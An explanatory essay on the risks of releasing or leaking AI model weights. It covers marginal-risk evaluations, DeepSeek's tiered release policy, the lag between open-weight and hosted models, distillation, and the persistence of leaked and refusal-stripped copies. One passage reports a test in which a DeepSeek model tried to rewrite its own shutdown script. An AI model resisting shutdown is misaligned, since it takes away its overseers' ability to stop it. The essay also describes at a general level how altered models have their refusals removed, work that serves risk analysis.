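OpenAI applied the marginal view before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model further to make it as dangerous as possible, imitating what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could do with the published weights. They compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

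The biology tests used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, because an attacker might get around the public version's refusals. The hacking tests included no comparison with open-weight models.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
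| Written answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed every test unless given hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, some open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publication might add a little biological ability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI took this into account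 when it decided to publish.

The comparison was unequal because the team trained only gpt-oss for harm. An attacker could have done the same to the rival models, which would probably then have scored higher. The true gap was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which supports OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk. It also means that the scores understated the danger of the models already in circulation.

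The scores measure danger only indirectly. Most of the tests used harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones, and they didn't measure how much a model helps a person in a laboratory, which researchers have studied in separate trials. Zhang notes that the best models on the test of practical laboratory knowledge, both open and hosted, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A new model can therefore be close to expert level and still add almost no risk, if competing models are too.

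OpenAI did not rely on marginal risk alone. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By then it was treating another hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. If OpenAI had asked only whether gpt-oss was worse than the most dangerous hosted model, it could have justified publishing a model considerably more dangerous than gpt-oss.

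### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy that makes the comparison with existing models a formal part of its release decisions. The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a model a separate tier for each area, since a model with unremarkable overall scores could still lead the field in one.

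| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted ones | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
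| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | Documented evidence that the remaining risk is far enough below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek's red lines are limits it says it will not cross. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company will not release a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. The policy therefore considers added risk for weaker models but sets an absolute limit for the most capable ones. A model weaker than one people can already download goes through ordinary checks, while a model that would make the best hosted abilities available to everyone has to pass a test that does not depend on its rivals.

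TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek tests every candidate without the filters it uses on its own service. About a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, had tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them.

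Both boundaries between the tiers move as other companies' models improve, so a model that belongs in L3 in January could belong in L2 by June with the same abilities. This matters less when DeepSeek leads the open-weight field, because any model that advances the field falls in L2 or higher, and somebody has to check it against the red lines. It matters more when a less careful company leads, because if that company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek can place a slightly weaker one in L1.

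The policy also depends heavily on DeepSeek's own judgement. DeepSeek sets no numerical limits, does not promise to publish its full analysis for L3 models, and draws the committee mainly from its own departments, though it may invite outside experts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with profit.

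Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, make a similar proposal on behalf of Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They recommend the heaviest checks for models more capable than the best hosted ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them. But they want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its holders can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall it. The proposal combines the two views by using marginal risk to set how much checking a model gets and permanence to justify a stricter limit.

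### The rising baseline

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk. In an invented example, the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack starts at 1% a year, and a regulator approves any release that raises it by no more than half a percentage point. Developers then publish ten models that each raise it by 0.4 points. The regulator approves all ten, and the chance reaches 5% a year.

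| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 4.6% | 5.0% | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |

The regulator approves all ten, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to five times what it was. If a single developer had proposed going straight to the tenth model, the regulator would have refused, because the increase of 4 percentage points is eight times the limit. The final risk is the same in both cases, so a rule that allows one and forbids the other is a poor guide to what is safe.

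This objection has wide support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it the "boiling frog" problem, and Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning in the 2026 edition, which Tse and colleagues cite. Wallace and colleagues also accept it, even though their study served to justify a release. They warn that a series of open-weight models could reach high or critical levels of danger without any clear jump.

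*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release by the one before. It adds that the baseline includes hosted models, which providers can withdraw. Suppose a developer publishes a model because a hosted service already offers the same ability. If the provider then shuts down the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for almost three weeks, the published copies remain, but the comparison that justified publishing them no longer holds. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with the open-weight Kimi K2 is therefore a better argument for release than its comparison with the hosted o3.

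Defenders of the marginal view have two good replies. The first is that the added risks overlap. Ten equally capable models are not ten times as dangerous as one, so only releases more capable than anything already available should count towards the total. The second is that defences can improve between releases, which is why Kapoor and colleagues include them in step 5. In the example, if better defences cut the chance by 0.4 percentage points after each release, it would return to 1% before the next one. This second reply depends on somebody building those defences and on their keeping pace with new releases.

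As a remedy, the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* proposes setting a level of tolerable risk before measuring any marginal risk. With a ceiling of 3%, the regulator in the example would approve five releases and refuse the sixth. DeepSeek's red lines and OpenAI's "High" level are attempts at such a ceiling, though each company set its own.

A fixed ceiling works less well once somebody has broken it. Suppose a company in another country publishes the sixth model anyway, raising the chance to 3.4%. Every later release is then above the ceiling, even if it adds no risk. Refusing the releases that add no risk would make nobody safer and would deprive people of useful models, so the regulator has to consider marginal risk again to separate them from the releases that do add risk. A ceiling therefore works best when it binds every developer able to reach it, which is why Amodei wants testing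 before release to be worldwide.

### A leak with nothing to compare it to

By the same reasoning, the marginal risk of a leak depends on which model leaks. Thieves gain almost nothing from an old model that is weaker than several anyone can download. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, waives its duties to protect unreleased weights when a model is inferior to an open-weight one already on the market.

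A leak of a hosted model that the public could already use adds more risk. Before the leak, attackers could use the model only through filters, and the developer might notice and ban them. How much they gain depends on how well those controls worked, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such controls work well.

If the leaked model is one the developer has kept for itself or a few trusted customers, such as Claude Mythos 5, there may be no open-weight model that comes close. The leak then gives attackers both the model's abilities and freedom from every control. Nobody could excuse the added risk by pointing to a comparable open model, as OpenAI could point to Kimi K2 to excuse the small increase in risk from gpt-oss. In this case, people who hold the marginal view should agree with those who stress permanence that developers need to guard their best weights closely.

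A public leak also raises the baseline for judging other developers' releases. If thieves post a leading model online, any developer with a similar one can argue that publishing it adds little risk, because criminals already have the stolen copy. Companies and universities that avoid stolen weights could then use the new model legally, as could people who were unable to get the stolen one running. If regulators count leaked models in the baseline, a single theft could be used to justify many releases, but if they exclude them, they would keep legitimate users from a capability that criminals already have.

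## The view that a leak only brings the date forward

People who hold the third view think that a leak mainly leaves the world less time to prepare, because the ability was about to spread anyway. Training a model of a given ability costs less each year, so models that only a few companies can build today will soon be ones that many more can build.

Some government agencies already seem to think this way about hacking. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities away from malicious people, and agreed with them.

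### Falling training costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money a developer spends on computing, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time. The number of operations AI chips provide per dollar has roughly doubled every two years. From 2012 to 2022, better methods halved every nine months the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition.

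Together, those two rates halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $8 million in two years and $600,000 in four. Two cases that Pilz and colleagues cite come close to this pace. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

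The same progress also gives the richest developers a better model for the same money, so they tend to reach each new dangerous ability before everybody else. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period, when governments can build defences and developers can use their stronger models to protect people from the weaker ones that are about to spread. They doubt that this will work everywhere. In biotechnology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a biological agent that somebody designed with a slightly weaker model.

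Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. That assumption fails when weights are published or stolen, because the new holder doesn't have to pay for training. They call the spread that follows publication irreversible, but they think the ability would have spread anyway, a few years later and at lower cost.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

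Toner thinks such a plan can work against the most advanced systems, because training them takes enormous computing clusters that few people have. It works badly against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, because that ability requires less and less hardware over time. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controls on real nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

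Toner would use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by helping power companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything as good, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She would also lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities for months or years and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. She is therefore not against guarding weights, only against treating it as a permanent solution.

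*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on what developers build and who gets it. Those controls become less practical as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses along with bad ones.

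Neither work claims that adaptation is certain to succeed. Toner writes that a buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about our chances of adapting if several new threats arrive within a few years.

### What the lost time costs

The harm a leak adds is the extra chance of an attack in each year, summed from the leak until the date when equal ability would have been free anyway, and multiplied by the damage one attack does:

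H = S × ∫₀ᵀ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] dt

S is the severity of an attack, T is the time until people could have downloaded an equally capable model, and p₁ and p₀ are the yearly chances of an attack with and without the leak.

As a made-up example, if the annual risk were 2% with the leak and 0.5% without it, the leak would add 1.5 percentage points each year for as long as the difference lasted.

| | Equal ability free after 6 months | After 5 years | Never |
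|---|---|---|---|
| Defences stand still | 0.75 points | 7.5 points | Keeps growing |
| Defences halve the extra chance each year | 0.63 points | 2.10 points | 2.16 points |

If an attack kills a million people, the top row corresponds to 7,500 expected deaths over six months and 75,000 over five years. If defences steadily halve the extra chance each year, the total never exceeds about 2.2 percentage points (1.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), or 22,000 expected deaths, even if no equally capable model ever becomes freely available. Better defences make little difference over six months because they have had little time to work.

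Someone who thinks the added danger is permanent expects the top right of this table, and someone who thinks a leak only brings the date forward expects the left-hand column. In that column, the leak stops adding danger after six months, but only because an attack would by then be just as likely without the leak.

The table's figures are also for a single theft. A spy with lasting access to a developer's servers can take each new model as it appears. If every generation has the same 1.5-point gap over what is freely available, five years of access adds 7.5 points, even though open-weight models catch up with each stolen model within six months.

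### How far open-weight models trail

The most important number for this view is the capability lag, the time between a hosted model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers usually measure it by finding the earliest hosted model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and counting the months between their release dates.

The most detailed measurement of hacking ability comes from AISI's July 2026 study. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as web attacks, cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. The easiest 18 required a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,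 which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. This range imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Over ten runs, it averaged about as many steps as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than it and was not the best model at hacking in its own time.

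AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Seven months is too low for DeepSeek's model on the long attack. AISI trusts its cyber range results less than its short-task results, because it has few ranges and could not tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or persistence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, compared with $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

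CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reached a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, but only GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, also found GLM-5.2 a few months behind, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI's head, Henry Papadatos, doubts that defenders can use such a short time well. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

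The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general ability. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Eight points is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its measurements, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025. It also lists a separate hacking result from October 2026, in which the newer GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

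| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step attack | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2), over 7 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months (average since January) |
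| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

An open-weight model may still be too big for most people to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A group that has no data centre and doesn't want to rent one may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests.

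### Why the largest jumps may take longer to match

All these figures describe how long open-weight models took to reach abilities they now have. After a leak of today's best model, the relevant lag is how long they will take to reach an ability they don't have yet. *How far behind are open models?* raises this problem for an earlier case, DeepSeek R1, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. It is unclear whether that was the lag when o1-preview came out or when R1 caught up. The difference hardly matters when both sides progress steadily, but it does when one suddenly jumps ahead.

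yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows how far apart the two can be. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index of general ability, the same as a hosted model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60, and the 3.4 months give no indication of when an open-weight model will get there.

Hacking ability made such a jump in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw), and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13). If open-weight models keep to the old trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, which is the usual 4 to 7 months plus those 7. AISI also warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight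 models will repeat the recent jumps.

The evidence since then is mixed. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a score of 54.4% in its own tests, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. CAISI and Z.ai may have run the test differently, but the open-weight score rose from about 37% of the leader's to about 70%, faster than the trend would suggest. Z.ai said the skill emerged in post-training, the later stage of training, which is a form of the sudden improvement that worried Toner.

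In a six-hour test of writing exploits, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym, a test of crashing programs through known flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. That lead is weak evidence because Epoch AI considers CyberGym nearly saturated, with the best models already scoring about as high as its faulty questions allow.

Saturated tests also hide the lag in other subjects. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition mathematics problems, one point below Mythos Preview. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have trained for, it scored 41.7%, compared with 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

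Open-weight models also trail hosted models by more on long attacks than on short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to hosted models on bounded problems. But GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, and GPT-5.2, then six months old, did better on them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint American and British test in which the open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit.

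Several observers therefore think test scores make open-weight models look closer to hosted models than they are. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects open-weight models cope less well with unfamiliar problems, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says hosted models are sturdier than open ones with the same scores. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells hosted models, but CAISI's unpublished test points the same way.

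### Distillation, chips and the choice to publish

The lag need not stay at half a year. Many open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Open-weight developers can invent better methods, but the leaders have at least as many talented researchers. They can also copy the leaders' ideas, but the leaders copy theirs too. Academics copied DeepMind's ideas when they came close to reproducing its protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

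Distillation, or training on another model's answers, helps the side with fewer resources more. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that it cuts the computation needed for broad ability severalfold, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it. Collecting enough text is feasible. A developer can distil DeepSeek R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

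Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, into a model with 32 billion, the score on a hard mathematics contest fell from 79.8% to 72.6%. A version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also thinks a developer needs large-scale training by trial and error to match the best reasoning models. But it expects much bigger savings for developers who want only one narrow skill. A group that wants a model for hacking may need little beyond that skill.

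Distillation explains an uncertain share of the current lag. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying and how much from its developers' ingenuity. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them.

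A leak would make distillation easier, because someone running a stolen copy can generate training text without facing account bans or usage limits. A leak can therefore bring forward the release of the next open-weight model, which people who never obtain the stolen weights could also use.

The supply of chips matters at least as much. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000, and that he expected the shortage to last at least three years. An American official believes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips it smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Amodei wants the United States to block such access to chips and stop industrial-scale distillation. Both measures would hold back Anthropic's competitors, but they would also give defenders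 more time.

Developers also choose whether to publish their weights. Meta championed open weights in 2024 and then moved towards keeping its best models closed, while Baidu moved towards open weights after DeepSeek R1 succeeded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October, though, the model ranked highest for hacking among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index. Interconnects expects Chinese open-weight developers to have funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to show 3 to 9 months later.

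If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the lag could grow from months to years. That would help defenders, but a leak would then bring the date forward by years too. A government that lengthens the lag by restricting chips and distillation therefore has more reason to make sure developers guard their weights.

### A theft that leaves no lead time

Adaptation requires that defenders have the best model for a period before attackers do. Anthropic provided such a period by first giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations then reported serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, though some of that rise probably came from the extra spending rather than the model's skill. Repairs may still reach users too slowly, but the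 organisations could start work before attackers had the same tool. If somebody had stolen the weights in early April, the organisations would have had no head start.

Testers count the lag from a model's release, but developers have their models for some time before that. Someone who steals an unreleased model gains that time on top of the measured lag. For example, the public first got a model of the Mythos family on 9 June, two months after the partners did, and Anthropic had working versions before April.

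A catastrophe can also happen within a short window, and the free release of an equally capable model afterwards would not undo the deaths. With the invented figures above, a six-month window and an attack that kills ten million people, the leak causes 75,000 expected deaths.

The view is weakest in biology, because keeping weights secret gains much less time than defenders need. Amodei expects that defending against an engineered virus would take several years even in the best case, as vaccine production did during COVID-19. If open-weight models are about to acquire the same ability, keeping one model's weights secret delays the danger by six months, and defenders will still be unprepared when the delay ends. Gaining the years they need would also require keeping the ability out of the models that developers publish.

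## Whether leaked copies can be withdrawn or suppressed

If a leak shortens the time the world has to prepare, removing the copies would restore some of that time. Four models that leaked or that their owners withdrew show what has happened to such copies so far. None of the four could give serious help with a pandemic virus or an autonomous cyberattack, so the owners had little reason to try to remove copies, and only Meta appears to have tried.

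### Four models that stayed in circulation

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon available through several torrents, in which users' computers share pieces of a file with one another without a central server. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page for the model.

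Vice reported that Meta began asking sites to take the model down. On 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. The notice alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the project also infringed Meta's rights, so by the next day GitHub had acted against all 403 repositories in the network. But the torrents did not depend on GitHub. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which left it little reason to keep pursuing copies of the first model.

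The French company Mistral did not ask for its leaked model to be removed. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked file was quantised, meaning it stored each weight with fewer digits to save memory. By the time Mensch commented, somebody had converted it back to a format with more digits per weight. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the leaked model equalled or beat the strongest model Mistral had published in most early tests. Mensch only joked that the poster "might consider attribution". He also said the file carried a watermark, which can help a developer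 trace a leak but does not stop anybody from running the model.

Microsoft reacted much faster, deleting WizardLM-2 within hours of publishing it on 15 April 2024 because its researchers had forgotten a required test for toxic output such as insults and threats. Android Authority reproduces the team's apology. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, which sold access to models on its own servers, kept its copy running and said that the withdrawal had caused a surge of interest from people who presumed the model was toxic. A test that OctoAI arranged suggested otherwise, with a pass rate of 98% for WizardLM-2 and 89% for the model Microsoft had built it from.

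The company Runway removed the fourth model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face in August 2024. The model had been available since 2022. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Stanford researchers had found that it was the most popular model for making explicit images. One of the researchers wanted developers to withdraw models that could still produce images of child abuse. Runway said only that it was retiring code it no longer maintained. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said the model still circulated widely.

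In mid-2026 Hugging Face itself still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One user's page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, links to a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a match means the copy is exact. A site could use the hash to block exact copies, but this would miss another version linked on the same page, which stores the numbers in a more compact format and so has a different hash.

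Runway withdrew its model after almost two years and Microsoft after a few hours, but copies of both survived. Advance warning makes a removal even less effective. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model site Civitai announced that it would ban models made to depict real people. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and 404 Media found them moving the files to Hugging Face.

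These cases are strong evidence that a developer cannot withdraw a model by deleting its own upload. They are weaker evidence about whether a determined effort to remove other people's copies would work, since Meta's effort was brief and the other three companies seem to have made none.

### How quickly altered copies multiply

People who download a model often publish altered versions, most notably with its refusals removed. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automates removing refusals. He said he had stripped them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Insider's Russian summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. He also said that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded over 13 million times in total.

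The most recent count is from October 2026, when CBS News searched Hugging Face for "abliterated", the name of the technique Heretic uses, and found more than 8,000 models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives earlier figures for the same label. The studies *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), by Lin, Li and colleagues, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, looked for models altered by any method.

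| Source | Date | What it counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" | About 600 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | The same | Over 6,000 |
| CBS News | October 2026 | The same | Over 8,000 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | 2025 | Models altered by any method | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
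| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies of altered models | 8,164 |

The totals overstate the variety of models available, because many entries are the same model in a different format. After somebody removes a model's refusals, other users compress the modified model to run on home computers. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 such copies for every original. It concluded that deleting the first upload does little, because the copies are in other accounts and on other services.

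However, three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, and 10a Labs calls this group the narrowest point in the supply. One of them, Triangle104, disappeared from Hugging Face after the study's data collection, along with its 936 repackaged models. 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't give a count. If Hugging Face removed all three accounts, about half of the repackaged copies in the study would disappear from the site, but other users could remake them from the originals because the work is largely automatic.

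Removal might still reduce casual use, because convenience matters a great deal. 10a Labs also examined 1,643 programs on GitHub that use altered models, a quarter of them plainly designed for harm such as fraud or malware. 43% mentioned Ollama, a service that installs a model with a single command, and only 14% mentioned a direct download from Hugging Face. New programs became more common as Ollama matured, months before Heretic caused a jump in the number of altered models. A model that is missing from the convenient services would probably reach far fewer people, even if a torrent of it survived. (10a Labs had GPT-5 sort the entries and did not check the results by hand, so all its percentages are approximate.)

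Hosting sites have done little to test whether leaked copies can be suppressed. Lin, Li and colleagues found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models they identified, and the flag merely labels a model as unsuitable for some audiences.

### The campaign against Cobalt Strike

The best comparison for a sustained effort to suppress copies comes from ordinary software. Security teams use a program called Cobalt Strike to imitate an attacker inside their own networks. Criminals use unlicensed copies of old versions to break into hospitals and companies and install ransomware. In April 2023 its owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security information-sharing body for health organisations, in obtaining an American court order against this misuse. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) explains that the order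 let the three organisations seize internet domains that criminals used with the program. Microsoft warned at the outset that the work would take persistence.

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains and redirected their traffic, which cut criminals off from the machines they had infected. They also searched for servers running the program and sent notices to the companies hosting them. *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the faster removal to automation of this process. A server now lasts less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, the British police led an international operation that reported 690 addresses to service providers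 in 27 countries, which took down 593 of them (86%).

Fortra has not published its counting method. The partners can observe a copy only when it does something visible, so the 80% figure probably refers mostly to servers that respond on the internet. It would not include a copy on a criminal's hard drive. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* presents the figure as a fall in malicious use, which is different from a fall in visible copies. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better or moved to another tool. Still, the removals are well documented, and they show that persistent work can interrupt the use of a program even when nobody can withdraw the leaked copies.

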